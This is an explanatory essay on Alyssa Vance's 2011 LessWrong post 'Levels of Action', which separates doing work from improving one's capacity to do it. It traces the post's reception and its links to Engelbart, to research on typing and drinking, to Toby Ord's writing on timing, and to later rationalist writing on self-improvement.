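# "Levels of Action": doing the work versus improving one's capacity to do it

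## What the 2011 post says

Alyssa Vance's essay *Levels of Action* distinguishes doing useful work from getting better at doing it. Vance calls the first a Level 1 or object-level action and the second a Level 2 or meta-level action. She argues that most people spend too little time on improvement, while a bookish minority think so highly of it that they neglect the work. The essay appeared on 14 April 2011 on LessWrong, a community blog and forum about forming accurate beliefs and reaching one's goals.

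Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, founded LessWrong in March 2009. According to a history of the site on the EA Forum, the discussion board of effective altruism (a movement to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good), he stocked it with essays he had written for an older group blog, Overcoming Bias. LessWrong's users call having accurate beliefs "epistemic rationality" and achieving one's goals "instrumental rationality". By 2010, some of them doubted that the site did much for instrumental rationality.

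### The quarrel of September 2010

Anna Salamon (2010), in *Humans are not automatically strategic*, asked why people pursue their goals so ineffectively. She compares them to a child who fails a calculus test. Most possible answers are wrong and nothing steers the child toward the right ones, so the failure needs no special explanation. Adults are in much the same position with their goals. Salamon lists eight things that people do not do automatically, including asking what they are trying to achieve, working out how they could tell if they had achieved it, and testing methods outside their habits. Many people who see the sense of the list still won't act on it, because the part of the mind that reasons in words has little influence on the part that motivates. For example, Salamon knows that the glass floor of a tall building will hold her, but knowing this doesn't by itself change how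 she feels about walking on it.

In a footnote, Salamon wonders why people who type for hours a day keep typing with two fingers when they could try a typing tutor, and why people enter long training programmes "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries. Vance's essay links to Salamon's and uses two closely similar examples, a typing class and a law degree.

The comments on Salamon's post disappointed Patri Friedman. Salamon had asked for methods, but readers were debating how intelligent the average human is. Friedman complained that LessWrong preferred "the fun of debating and analyzing biases" to the dull trial and error of correcting them. His complaint soon had more votes than any other comment there, and he expanded it into a post, *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction* (2010). He argues that the hard part of achieving goals is directing one's attention to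 the tasks that matter, and that reading a stream of entertaining posts trains the opposite habit. He adds that readers count this time as self-improvement, which makes them less likely to do any real practice. He cites research on expertise that found skill comes from effortful practice that people do not inherently enjoy. He wanted a "rationality dojo" where small groups would meet in person and train under paid teachers.

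Friedman admits that he has argued his case only briefly, and much of it rests on his own experience and that of friends. He also conceded that the site probably did some good for readers who said they visited it for fun. A commenter under Salamon's post thought LessWrong should leave productivity to the self-help sites. Doubling someone's general productivity would have the same effect as persuading them to give 2% of their effort, instead of 1%, to what most needs doing, but the commenter thought the persuasion looked far easier.

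Friedman criticized people who mistake a pastime for Level 2 work. Seven months later, Vance criticized a different failure, in which a person may really improve but never uses the improvement.

LessWrong's wiki groups three uses of "meta" under one heading. The first is arguing about arguments, such as saying that we should worry about climate change because most scientists do, instead of arguing the issue itself by explaining the greenhouse effect. The second is appealing to general principles, as when people stop discussing one disputed rule and ask what makes any rule fair. The third is improving one's capacity to act, and the wiki's example is a course in project management. Vance's levels concern only this third use.

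### Additive work and multiplicative improvement

Vance begins with a hypothetical person who spends a hundred hours transcribing audio on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and earns about $100 at 2011 rates. This is a Level 1 action, one that directly moves the world from a less desirable state to a more desirable one. If the same person then takes a class and learns to type twice as fast, the class is a Level 2 action. It improves the world only by making Level 1 actions more effective, in this case every later job that involves typing. A Level 3 action does the same for Level 2 actions, and so on.

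One reader asked why the world is any better when the typist, rather than the employer, has the $100. Another answered that both sides prefer the trade, since the employer wanted the transcript more than the money. That answer doesn't refute the first reader's other point, that an "Evil Typist" could take the same class to do more harm per hour. The levels describe how an action produces its effects, whether good or bad.

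Vance thinks the most important difference is that Level 1 actions tend to add, while Level 2 actions tend to multiply. Ten hours at McDonald's pay ten times as much as one hour, but ten typing classes that each raise speed by 20% would make a typist 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times as fast, assuming the gains are independent. Several readers objected that nobody's typing improves like that. One of them offered a weaker claim, which is enough for most of the essay: a gain in skill multiplies the work one does afterwards. A person's total output is hours worked times output per hour. Level 1 actions supply the hours, and Level 2 actions raise the output of each.

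A worker who earns $20 an hour and cannot change that rate could make at most about $175,000 a year, even by working all 168 hours of every week. The gains from a year spent raising the hourly rate have no such limit and last for decades, though Vance grants that they are much harder to predict because they depend on the person's intelligence and methods.

Vance first concludes from this that most Americans spend too little time on the higher levels. Vance's example is a lawyer who spends thirty years practising law (Level 1), three years getting the degree (Level 2) and three minutes deciding what to do after college (Level 3). Some higher-level work takes little time. A few more hours on the career decision would be almost nothing compared with the thirty-three years that depend on it. In this scheme, being strategic about something is always one level above doing it. This rule is stricter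 than common usage; LessWrong's wiki, for example, counts planning a project as object-level work.

### A large number times zero

The second diagnosis concerns Vance's readers. People in "the nerdier communities" notice that the higher levels are often worth more at the margin, and then praise them at the expense of Level 1. But the higher levels multiply the work done at Level 1, so they produce nothing if there is no such work. Someone who takes only meta-level actions accomplishes less than a ten-year-old who has mowed the neighbour's lawn for a dollar.

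Vance has no data for either diagnosis and only suspects the second. The historical example is also weak. Vance says the ancient Greeks failed to invent science because they saw looking at the world as manual labour, fit for slaves, and calls Aristotle the extreme case, a philosopher who thought the noblest knowledge was the most useless. Readers pointed out that Aristotle spent much of his time examining plants and animals. A commenter gave a better example. At about 17, this reader had resolved to stay at "level 4", which meant mathematics and philosophy, the more esoteric the better. By 20, the reader had moved through mathematical logic to the theory of computation, had started to practise programming, and thought the whole approach "terribly backwards".

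Societies can have more levels of action than individuals can. In Vance's example, most daily labour is Level 1, engineering that makes labour more productive is Level 2, science that helps engineers is Level 3, and mathematics that helps scientists is Level 4. The mathematics does any good only if it is useful to the science, the science bears on the engineering in question, and people use the resulting devices well.

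The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, managed two such links, from science to engineering and from engineering to a working weapon. It had dozens of world-class scientists and hundreds of first-rate engineers. Vance compares a small group that attempts more links to a one-man beer pong business filing to go public.

One commenter qualified Vance's example by pointing out that a discovery at a high level can contribute to many projects at once, so it may fail in most of them and still be worth the effort because of the few where it succeeds. Finding one area where the higher-level work was useless therefore doesn't show that it was useless altogether. The need for an unbroken chain matters most for a single project with a single path down to Level 1, which is the case Vance has in mind.

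The essay has 188 points and 47 comments on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, which lists it second among the posts of that month. The comment with the most votes applied the scheme to LessWrong itself. It put dealing with human suffering at Level 1, sharing essays about how to think about the dangers of AI at Level 5, commenting on those essays at Level 6, and voting for the comment at Level 7.

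### Doing something, preferably something new

Vance's first remedy is to do something instead of nothing. Taking out the garbage, for example, empties the can and keeps the room from stinking. Vance compares the world to a house where nobody does the dishes, because many useful tasks that people already know how to do are left undone. Choosing the right task also matters, and Vance thinks that preventing threats to humanity's survival is worth far more than finding a better way to do biotech research. But even ten better options accomplish nothing if you never act on them.

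Vance guesses that people hold back from plainly useful tasks that are unlikely to do harm because large institutions instil an unconscious fear in them. On this account, a chief executive cannot know a hundred thousand workers as a tribesman knows a hundred neighbours, so the firm gives its workers rules to make them predictable, and they learn to avoid whatever nobody has told them to do. Vance recommends practising things that one feels inhibited about doing, and supports this with a correlation between drinking and income, which readers disputed. The advice does not depend on the guess about institutions.

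The second remedy is more original. Some readers thought it the best part of the essay, though one found it obvious and preferred the discussion of levels. Vance recommends Level 1 actions that one has not done before, because these work on both levels at once. A first trip to a grocery store provides food and teaches the shopper how grocery stores work, which makes every later trip easier. The drawback is a worse result the first time. For example, someone taking a bus for the first time might have arrived sooner on foot. Vance thinks this drawback is usually small, and that adults refuse to accept it because humans evolved to explore in childhood and settle into routine at about 14, in a world with few skills to learn.

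Reading about a task is no substitute for doing it, because the people who wrote the instructions always missed something or forgot to write it down. Programmers know this, so they test software even when they can't find anything wrong with it. Vance applies the same habit to ordinary life, saying that you should never assume you can do something, however simple it looks, until you have done it.

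A planner can correctly judge that each step of a long plan will probably work, and the plan can still be likely to fail. If a plan has ten steps that look simple but are new to the planner, and each has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If practice raises each step's chance to 99%, the chance that the whole plan succeeds rises to about 90%.

The figure of 0.35 assumes that the steps fail independently and that a single failure makes the whole plan fail. Many plans allow retries. If each step can be retried once at the same odds, it succeeds 99% of the time, which again brings the plan's chance of success to about 0.90. Vance makes the same point about botched first attempts in general, saying that you can just try again later. So the warning applies fully only where a failed step does serious damage or can't be retried.

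Practice also changes what a person can attempt next. People walk ten thousand steps without falling, and even a 50% chance of doing that requires the chance of a fall at each step to be below about one in 14,000. Nobody plans a walk step by step, because walking has become a single reliable unit. Vance argues that other skills work the same way. Once someone has done a sequence of Level 1 actions often enough to trust it, they can use it as one step in a longer plan, and assembling such plans is a Level 2 action. People can do something as intricate as taking a company public because they have done the parts many times.

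### Engelbart's A, B and C

The idea of ranking improvement above work, and improving how one improves above that, is older than the essay. Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse, built a theory of organisations on it. In *Toward High-Performance Organizations*, Engelbart (1992) calls an organisation's core business, such as making and selling its products, A activity. B activity improves how the organisation does A, and C activity improves how it does B. In examples from the Doug Engelbart Institute's *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement*, an aerospace firm producing a new plane is doing A, a team that brings in a better tool for tracking problems is doing B, and people who work out better ways to run trials of new tools are doing C.

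These match Vance's first three levels closely, but Engelbart calculates the gains differently. He calls an investment that boosts A a "one-shot boost". Gains start to compound with investments in B, because a better B raises the rate at which A improves, and a better C raises the rate at which that rate can increase. By this reckoning, a typing class gives a single boost, and only learning how to pick up skills faster would compound. Engelbart also looked for abilities that serve all three activities, such as spotting needs and learning from results, so that one investment would improve them all. His own laboratory worked this way in the 1960s. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *On Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ* describes how his researchers built a computer system for group work and immediately used it in their own, a larger-scale version of Vance's first trip to the grocery store.

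Vance does not mention Engelbart, and there is no known link between the two texts, so Engelbart's scheme counts as a precedent, not a source. Vance may well have come across Engelbart, though. A commenter recalls an earlier draft of the essay on the mailing list of New York's Overcoming Bias group, and Engelbart had come up on the Overcoming Bias blog in November 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were debating how fast an artificial intelligence might improve itself. Hanson imagined a company whose tools improved one another until it could more or less take over the world, and named Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying this.

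Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools sped up only the visible part of intellectual work. Cutting and pasting text is faster than retyping it, but the writer still has to think of good sentences and good arguments, and the tools don't help with that. If struggling with the typewriter is only a tenth as much of the work as the inventor supposes, an expected gain of 20% becomes 2%. Similarly, Vance's typing class could nearly double the output of someone who transcribes audio all day, but it would help a novelist much less.

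## When preparation pays and when to stop

The arithmetic in Vance's essay makes preparation look better than it is. One reader calculated that if every class raised typing speed by 20%, a typist who started at 20 words per minute would pass 1.6 billion after a hundred classes. The reader expected the gains from practice to be roughly logarithmic, with each class adding less than the one before.

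### Which gains multiply

Another reader accused Vance of cheating by assuming without argument that the gains from successive classes multiply. A commenter named skepsci thought it more plausible that classes multiply the work that comes after them but not each other. He or she guessed that the first few classes would each add about the same amount and later ones would add less.

An anonymous commenter suggested that Vance's claim about multiplying gains fits complementary skills better, such as typing and programming. Gains in some pairs of skills do multiply. A freelance writer who finishes articles 20% faster and learns to sell them for 20% more will earn 44% more per hour. Typing and programming are a weaker example. The time a program takes is typing time plus thinking time, so halving both only halves the total.

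Another commenter pointed out that Level 2 work also consists of concrete steps. Getting better at reading, for example, means doing particular things in a particular order. People can put these steps off as easily as the dishes, so deciding to improve accomplishes no more than deciding to work.

Another reader proposed adding a Level 0 for whatever people value for itself, such as happiness, since people don't do work like washing dishes for its own sake. Someone who enjoys reading about computer science would then be acting on Level 2 and Level 0 at once, and would get something out of it even if the reading never led to any work. This is a fair correction to Vance's claim that preparation without work comes to zero, but it doesn't answer Friedman's complaint that LessWrong readers counted their fun as practice.

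### What a typing course is worth

*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) compared people who had taken a typing course with people who hadn't. The test ran through the website of a company that offers typing courses. The 168,960 people in the final sample each read, memorised and typed 15 sentences, one at a time, typing as quickly and accurately as they could.

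People with typing training averaged 54.35 words per minute, and those without it averaged 49.00. This gap of about 11% is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 20 words per minute. Trained and untrained people also typed in very similar ways. A better predictor of speed was rollover, or pressing the next key before releasing the last one. Most of the fastest tenth did this for 40 to 70% of their keystrokes, while the slowest tenth hardly did it. Anna Feit, one of the researchers, said in a University of Cambridge notice that people who want to type faster needn't switch to touch typing, and that a few simple exercises can help.

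A typist cannot keep getting the same percentage gain from each additional class. Ten gains of 20% would take the average untrained typist from 49 words per minute to 303. The fastest people in the study typed 120 or more, a level the average untrained typist would reach after only five such gains. Dhakal and colleagues also found that people's average gap between keystrokes did not fall below about 60 milliseconds, which corresponds to a maximum of about 200 words per minute.

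The study compares groups but is not an experiment. People who type a lot may be more likely to take a course, which would exaggerate its effect, or slow typists may be more likely to take one, which would hide it. Most participants were young, two thirds were American, and they had come to the site because they were interested in their typing. An earlier and much smaller laboratory study found no difference in speed between trained and untrained typists. The study also didn't compare people who had taken one course with people who had taken several, so its data can't show how fast the gains shrink.

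### The stopping point

Even if gains did compound, people would still need to stop preparing at some point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has 20 periods to divide between classes and work, and takes the classes first. If each class takes one period and raises speed by 20%, then n classes give a total output of (20 − n) × 1.2^n, where 1 is what an untrained person produces in one period. Output is 20 with no classes, peaks at about 77 with 14 or 15, and falls to zero with 20, because no time remains for work.

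The answer changes a lot if the gains don't compound. In the middle column of the table below, each class adds 20% of the original speed, which is skepsci's guess for the first few classes. In the last column, the gains halve with each class, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on.

| Classes taken | Gains compound | Each class adds the same amount | Gains halve each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
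| 1 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| 2 | 25.9 | 25.2 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 37.3 | 30.0 | 21.6 |
| 8 | 51.6 | 31.2 | 17.5 |
| 14 | 77.0 | 22.8 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each class brings half the gain of the one before, the best number of classes is two, for an output of 23.8. That is only 19% more than taking none, and taking five or more produces less than taking one.

These stopping points follow from a simple rule. Suppose r periods remain and the next class would raise speed by a fraction g. Working straight away produces r units of work at the current speed, and taking the class first produces (r − 1) × (1 + g). The class is worth taking if r is greater than 1 + 1/g. A 20% gain needs more than 6 remaining periods, a 10% gain more than 11, and a 5% gain more than 21. In the halving case, the third class would add 5% with only 18 periods left, so it isn't worth taking. More time justifies more classes,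 but not in proportion. Someone with 200 periods instead of 20 should take six classes instead of two.

By this rule, the typing course seems worth taking even though its effect is small. If the course causes the whole 11% gap, a typist recovers the time spent on it once the total time, including the course, reaches about ten times the course's length. Someone who types for three hours a day would recover the time spent on a 20-hour course in about two months. This holds only for work that is limited by typing speed.

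At the other extreme, a reader gave the example of people who spend far too long deciding what to order in a restaurant. The decision affects only one meal, so almost no amount of deliberation is worth the time. The reader advised either ordering something tasty or working out a good way of choosing and using it at every later meal.

The rule also assumes that a skill lasts once learned. A commenter who swam competitively for five years learned that even staying at the same level takes continual practice. If a skill fades like this, maintaining it takes up part of every later period, so the class is worth less.

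### Getting started

Knowing when to stop preparing helps only if you then start work, and Vance thinks unconscious fear often prevents that. The essay's evidence is that people who drink more alcohol tend to earn more. Drinking doesn't make anyone cleverer, more skilled or more hard-working, so Vance infers that it helps by lowering inhibitions. Drunk people do many stupid things but also some useful ones, such as meeting new people, and others forget the stupid ones. A commenter asked whether success might cause the drinking, or a third factor might cause both.

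Later research supports the commenter. People inherit genes from their parents more or less at random, and some variants incline people to drink more. Since a high income can't change anyone's genes, researchers can use these variants to estimate how drinking itself affects income, a method called Mendelian randomisation. *The causal effects of health conditions and risk factors* (Harrison, Davies and colleagues, 2020) applied it to UK Biobank, a large British health study. In an ordinary regression, household income was £442 higher for every five extra units of alcohol a week, the kind of correlation Vance had in mind. In the main genetic analysis, the same increase in drinking lowered income by £2,446. A second genetic analysis, which split the sample, estimated a loss of £509, with a margin of error that included zero. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but neither genetic analysis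 shows a gain.

*Effects of alcohol consumption on employment and social outcomes* (Campbell, Green and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on 230,775 working-age UK Biobank participants. Heavier drinking reduced men's odds of having a higher household income (odds ratio 0.59, where 1 means no effect). Another estimation method gave 0.89 for men, which was consistent with no effect. The study found no clear effect on household income among women. It warns that the effects of alcohol may depend on the amount, so moderate drinking could still help some people.

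Vance's explanation was partly social. East Asia offers a more direct test of it, because about half the population there has some genetic intolerance to alcohol and drinking with colleagues is an important part of working life. In *Is Asian flushing syndrome a disadvantage in the labor market?* (2023), Kawaguchi, Lee and colleagues surveyed working men in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea and measured their alcohol tolerance with a skin patch. Men who could tolerate alcohol drank significantly more but did not earn more or work longer hours. About 3,500 men took part, according to the University of Tokyo's *Better social drinkers don't earn more* (2023), though the roughly 500 Koreans all lived in Seoul and 92% of them had been to college.

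Vance's advice was to practise doing things that feel uncomfortable. None of these researchers tested that, so it may still be good advice, but the correlation with alcohol is not evidence for it.

### Adding another level

Adding a level of preparation beyond the first raises the expected result if its gain, multiplied by its chance of improving the level below, is greater than 1. For example, a level that triples the result but works only half the time multiplies the expected result by 1.5.

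Now suppose that someone stacks four such levels on top of the direct work, and that each link holds or fails independently. The expected multiplier is 1.5^4, or about 5.1, but the chance that all four links hold is only 0.5^4, or about 6%. If they all hold, the result is 81 times as large; otherwise there is no result. Peter Hurford later used chained probabilities like these to warn about meta work in effective altruism.

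A funder who can make this bet many times may accept it, even though a person with one career may reasonably refuse it. With 11 such projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is slightly better than even, provided the projects are independent. If all 11 rely on the same engineers to take up the results, they could easily all fail together.

The calculation assumes that if one link in the chain fails, nothing of value remains. That is true of a mathematician whose theorem is meant for scientists who never use it, but the typist can still type as fast after a useless class as before it and has lost only the time. In this respect, improving one's own work is much safer than working at the top of a chain and depending on other people for the rest.

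### What to do early and what to leave until later

In the 20-period example, the classes come first because a class in the last period would have no work left to improve. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how far this reasoning applies to decades-long efforts to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Ord doesn't mention Vance, but he also separates object-level work from meta-level work, and argues that the value of each depends on when people do it.

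Ord's first reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a problem is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. He imagines someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that another risk was more serious, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that policy would have been a better approach, or that mainstream researchers would have done her work anyway. She couldn't have known this in advance, but she could have reduced her exposure to bad luck by doing the direct work later.

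Three kinds of meta-level work gain from an early start. One is course setting, Ord's term for checking whether an effort is heading in the right direction and changing it if not. The sooner a movement corrects a mistake, the less work it wastes. Another is self-improvement, such as getting a degree at the start of a career instead of near the end. Ord counts only lasting improvements that need little upkeep, which would exclude the swimmer's fitness. He applies the same reasoning to organisations, which benefit for longer the sooner they become efficient or less likely to collapse.

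The third is growth, which resembles the compounding in Vance's example more than typing classes do. One of Vance's readers described a petition on which signing is Level 1, recruiting signers is Level 2 and recruiting recruiters is Level 3. New recruits can recruit others, whereas one typing class doesn't produce another. Ord thinks an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. By comparison, money in a bank or the stock market might take two or three decades to buy twice as much labour. He expects growth to level off once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest, and warns that growing too fast could change its values or make it more likely to collapse.

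Some direct work also has to start early because its stages must be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so adding researchers at the last minute can't fully make up for a late start. Ord is less sure of this consideration than of the others because he doesn't know how many years ahead such research needs to begin.

He concluded that people working on existential risk should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, then shift towards research on specific risks in the decades after. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He gave no calculation for these judgements. He also allowed for some early research, for example to find out whether a risk is real,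 to win academic respect, or to keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive, but he valued it mainly for how it helps course setting, self-improvement and growth.

Uncertainty about the problem is also a reason to prepare in ways that suit many problems. Money, political influence and committed supporters keep their value if the most important risk turns out not to be the one expected. In Vance's terms, they have more possible paths down to Level 1 than research on one particular danger, which may have only one.

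Ord's schedule depended heavily on how much time was left. In 2014 he cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gave his own median date for AI that transforms the world as 2038, but he thought it could plausibly come in three years or in a hundred. Ord still defends projects that take years to have an effect, such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book needs about five years, and he put the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so a book would keep about 80% of its expected value. By the same test as for an extra level, its value before that reduction would have to be at least 1.25 times that of the best alternative with an immediate effect.

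He also gives a reason for doing direct work now, one that was not in his 2014 essay. Fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so each person's contribution counts for more, and in some cases this outweighs the risk that a slow project finishes too late. He therefore recommends that the community as a whole pursue a mix of quick and slow projects. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly argues that there is more time to build up resources and understanding if advanced AI is further away, while direct work to prevent an AI takeover probably achieves most if it is close.

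## Self-improvement among rationalists after 2011

Ord was advising a whole field on how to spend several decades, while most of the LessWrong users who took up Vance's levels wanted personal advice on which abilities to practise, in what order, and when to stop practising and use them.

### The posts that link to Vance

An archived copy of Vance's essay lists the five highest-scoring posts that link to it. Four are about self-improvement, and one is about cooperation among effective altruists.

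Anna Salamon's *Learned Blankness* (2011) is by far the most popular of these. When her dishwasher broke, Salamon asked a friend to look at it because he was good with mechanical things. He pointed at a pool of water and said the drain was clogged. She could have worked this out herself, but she had classed the problem as mechanical and stopped thinking. She calls this habit learned blankness, after the psychologist Martin Seligman's "learned helplessness". She objects to people treating a whole subject as closed to their own reasoning, but not to their calling a plumber who knows more than they do.

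Salamon gives three reasons why people do this: habit, fear of discovering that they are incompetent, and the wish to avoid a quarrel with a boss or spouse. Her remedies include writing down as many questions about the subject as you can in ten minutes, and doing ordinary tasks that are new to you. Vance also recommends unfamiliar tasks, but Salamon better explains why people need the advice. Readers can ask whether her reasons apply to them, whereas Vance blamed a fear that large institutions instil, which is hard to check.

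One of her readers had spent half an hour trying to fix a toilet before learning that a roommate had turned the water off, and now knows to check the water first. Others defended delegation, arguing that an army officer should tell a sergeant to dig the trench, though it helps to know enough to notice if the sergeant is digging it wrong. A person can learn a little about many tasks quickly, but learning to do them all well would leave no time for anything else.

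Raemon's *Drawing Less Wrong*, a series of posts from 2011, applies the idea to a single skill. Raemon thinks that drawing consists of many smaller skills, several of them similar to those used in clear thinking. He calls learning to draw properly a "high level action", because beginners have to give up the comfortable way of drawing and do exercises that at first produce nothing worth looking at. After teaching two four-hour workshops, he estimated that a student needs three to five hours to understand why the old habits must go, and six to ten to show any improvement. Someone who quits after five hours has therefore spent at least half the time needed to improve, with no improvement yet. A short trial can mislead because the early classes seem useless.

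The exercises don't work for everyone. One reader took a college class that met twice a week for a semester and consisted mostly of 30-second sketches of a live model, the exercise Raemon recommends. The reader did not improve at all.

D_Malik (2011) had the same idea as Vance independently, and found the earlier essay only after writing *Let Your Workers Gather Food*. The post starts from computer strategy games in which players use the food their workers gather to produce more workers. A player who sets all the early workers to gathering food soon has an enormous workforce. The game's designers limit this growth by raising the food needed for each new worker and capping the population, and a rival may attack before the player has any soldiers.

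D_Malik thought people could do something similar with time, by using it to get better at using time. The limits are similar. People make the easiest improvements first, human brains have limited capacity, and work on one level is wasted without enough work on the level below.

D_Malik claimed that an average LessWrong user who did nothing but self-improvement for a year could get rid of procrastination and cognitive bias and learn to ignore pain. A reader asked why nobody had yet done it, not even the site's top contributors. D_Malik gave up the claim and suggested ten years instead, which the reader thought just as arbitrary. Another reader's wife had tried to ignore pain and work without rest, and was miserable much of the time.

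D_Malik did recognize that the argument depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If each gain leads to another k times as large, the gains add up to twice the first when k is 0.5 and ten times the first when k is 0.9. The total can grow without limit only if k is at least 1, and D_Malik had no evidence that it ever is for people. Learning to manage your time may free an hour a day, but using that hour to study time management is unlikely to free another.

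The fifth post, *The Values to Actions Decision Chain* (2018), is about groups. A charity's director, web developer and donors must each do their own part well and also understand why the others' more abstract or more practical work matters. By 2018, effective altruists had their own vocabulary for the idea and did not need Vance's. A commenter on the EA Forum asked what the post added to the "different levels of meta" they already talked about.

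Vance's documented influence is therefore small. One of these five authors had the idea independently, and the others used it in passing or adapted it to their own subjects. By comparison, well over a hundred posts and comments link to *Humans are not automatically strategic*, the 2010 essay by Salamon that Vance built on, and new ones were still appearing in 2026.

### Which improvement comes first

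Vance's levels don't help much in choosing between kinds of self-improvement, since a typing class and a course of therapy are both Level 2. Luke Muehlhauser took up this problem in *Where to Intervene in a Human?* (2012), borrowing from the systems analyst Donella Meadows, who had ranked twelve places to intervene in a system such as a company or an economy. In her ranking, changing the size of a flow or the length of a delay usually has little effect. Changing the rules has more, and changing the system's goals, or the way of thinking behind them, has the most.

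Muehlhauser's example is Intel, which began by making memory chips and by 1985 had been losing money on them for years. Andy Grove, who ran the company with Gordon Moore, asked Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board fired them both. Moore answered at once that he would get Intel out of memory chips. Grove asked why they shouldn't do it themselves, and Intel switched to microprocessors. Muehlhauser presumes that Grove and Moore had already tried changing projects, products and middle management, none of which could have helped much while the company was in the wrong market.

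Muehlhauser suspected that people who try to improve themselves make the mistake Intel had been making. Some were experimenting with neurofeedback, in which people watch a live display of their own brain activity and try to change it. He thought this was the best next step only for someone who had already fixed nearly everything else, and that almost nobody had. People choose such projects because they are fun, because they haven't thought about the alternatives, or because they doubt they could do anything harder.

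Muehlhauser guesses that most people should improve their motivation first, since they need it to carry out any other improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone plans five changes that would each raise their output by 10%. Carrying out only one would raise it by 10%, but if more motivation let them carry out three, it would rise by about 33%. Muehlhauser makes exceptions for people with a crippling illness or emotional problem, who need to treat it first, and for people who live somewhere so bad that they should move before trying anything else.

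Muehlhauser offered this as brainstorming and knew of little research on the question. His scheme also combines two different scales. Vance counts the steps between an action and its result, while Meadows ranks interventions by how much of the system they change. An action can rank differently on the two scales. Getting enough sleep is only one step from better work, but for an exhausted person it may be worth more than any amount of strategy. A reader noticed that Muehlhauser uses "low level" for Intel's foundations and later "highest level" for the most powerful interventions.

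Some of the answers he received were more practical than the theory. One reader with a long-standing acne problem wrote down every morning whether there were new spots, what face wash they had used and what they had eaten. The record soon led to a treatment that worked. The reader also tracked a semester's working hours in a spreadsheet that was far too complicated but still helped them use their time somewhat better. Keeping a record takes a minute a day and helps one choose the next improvement, so it is worth trying before anything expensive.

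Another reader proposed starting with ordinary work and going up a level only when something blocks progress. A paperclip factory worker who wants to make more paperclips might first try overtime, then find that tiredness is the obstacle and start sleeping properly, and then take lessons. Up to this point, the number of paperclips measures progress. Then the worker realises that the real aim was money and changes jobs, and later decides that free time matters more than money. These last two changes may be wise, but each replaces the measure of success, so it becomes harder to tell whether the later steps are improvements.

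### Training people to think

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which Salamon helped to found in 2012, set out to teach people to think and plan better. Her 2010 essay had already made the basic case for training, arguing that people rarely do what would help just because they know it would. She thought that practice could change their automatic reactions, but that hardly anyone practises this unprompted. If she is right, reading essays about rationality will not be enough. CFAR's workshops, which lasted four days each in January and March 2013, were close to the "rationality dojo" that Patri Friedman had asked for.

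Muehlhauser found the Intel story on CFAR's new website, on a page explaining what rationality is. The story makes an attractive case for thinking skills, because asking what an outsider would do in your place takes a minute, and here the answer redirected the work of a whole company. In Vance's terms, it resembles the few extra hours a future lawyer could spend choosing a career.

Grove's story is weak evidence, though. One of Muehlhauser's readers complained that it comes from Grove's own book, written after the decision had turned out well. Executives who asked themselves the same question and then abandoned a good business don't write such books. Even if the story is accurate, it doesn't show that a workshop can teach people to ask the right question at the right time.

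Another commenter's more general objection was that people who deceive themselves will also deceive themselves about whether their self-improvement is working, so they may only get better at self-deception. The commenter thought that in technical fields, where people can't fool themselves about results for long, the only visible self-improvement is training on hard problems with tests. A mathematics student quickly finds out that a proof is wrong, but someone who has learned a new way to make life decisions may wait years for a result and never learn what the alternative would have brought.

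By the rule for typing classes, a four-day workshop that permanently raised a person's output by 1% would make up for the time it took in about 400 working days, or less than two years, leaving aside the fee. So CFAR's workshops could be worth attending even if their effect were too small for participants to notice, and participants' enthusiasm or disappointment can't settle whether they are. But an effect that small would be very hard to prove. If people's output typically differs from the average by 20%, researchers would need about 6,000 people who attended and 6,000 comparable people who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% gain. For a 10% gain, they would need about 63 in each group.

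Salamon later wrote a post on why CFAR "didn't get farther" with what she called a "real/efficacious art of rationality". LessWrong users were still discussing the post in August 2025.

### Starting before you are ready

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Dive In* for people who want to do something important but can't commit to anything, often because they can't convince themselves that any particular task is worth doing. He contrasts Alice, who pursues a bad plan, with Bob, who builds his general abilities while waiting for a good one.

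Bob avoids wasting effort on a plan that will fail, and his abilities should be useful whatever he eventually does. But they accomplish nothing until he starts, and he can always find something else to learn first. If his preparation triples the value of what he does later, but he has only a one-in-four chance of ever starting, he can expect to accomplish 25% less than if he had started without it. Alice, meanwhile, finds out what is wrong with her plan, including the surprises that Vance thought no amount of reading could reveal.

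The argument for Alice is weaker if her plan could do serious harm, or if she is too attached to it to notice that it is failing. Soares's advice partly deals with the second problem. He wants people to learn to feel conviction even when they are very uncertain, and to weigh their options so thoroughly that no part of them wants to reopen the decision. They should reconsider only when they meet new evidence or ideas that would have changed the result. Alice would then have a reason to stop if she got bad news about the plan, but not if she was just nervous. Soares also thinks people find good things to do through hands-on work, so Alice is more likely than Bob to come across a better plan.

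One of Vance's readers had seen both kinds of failure among people of the same age. Some had worked as lifeguards and swimming instructors at the same pool for four years, earning $11 an hour. Others kept starting projects and dropping them because none was what they really wanted to do. Soares's advice would help the second group. The lifeguards already work hard at Level 1 and need the advice Vance gave most Americans, which is to spend more time thinking about where the work is leading.

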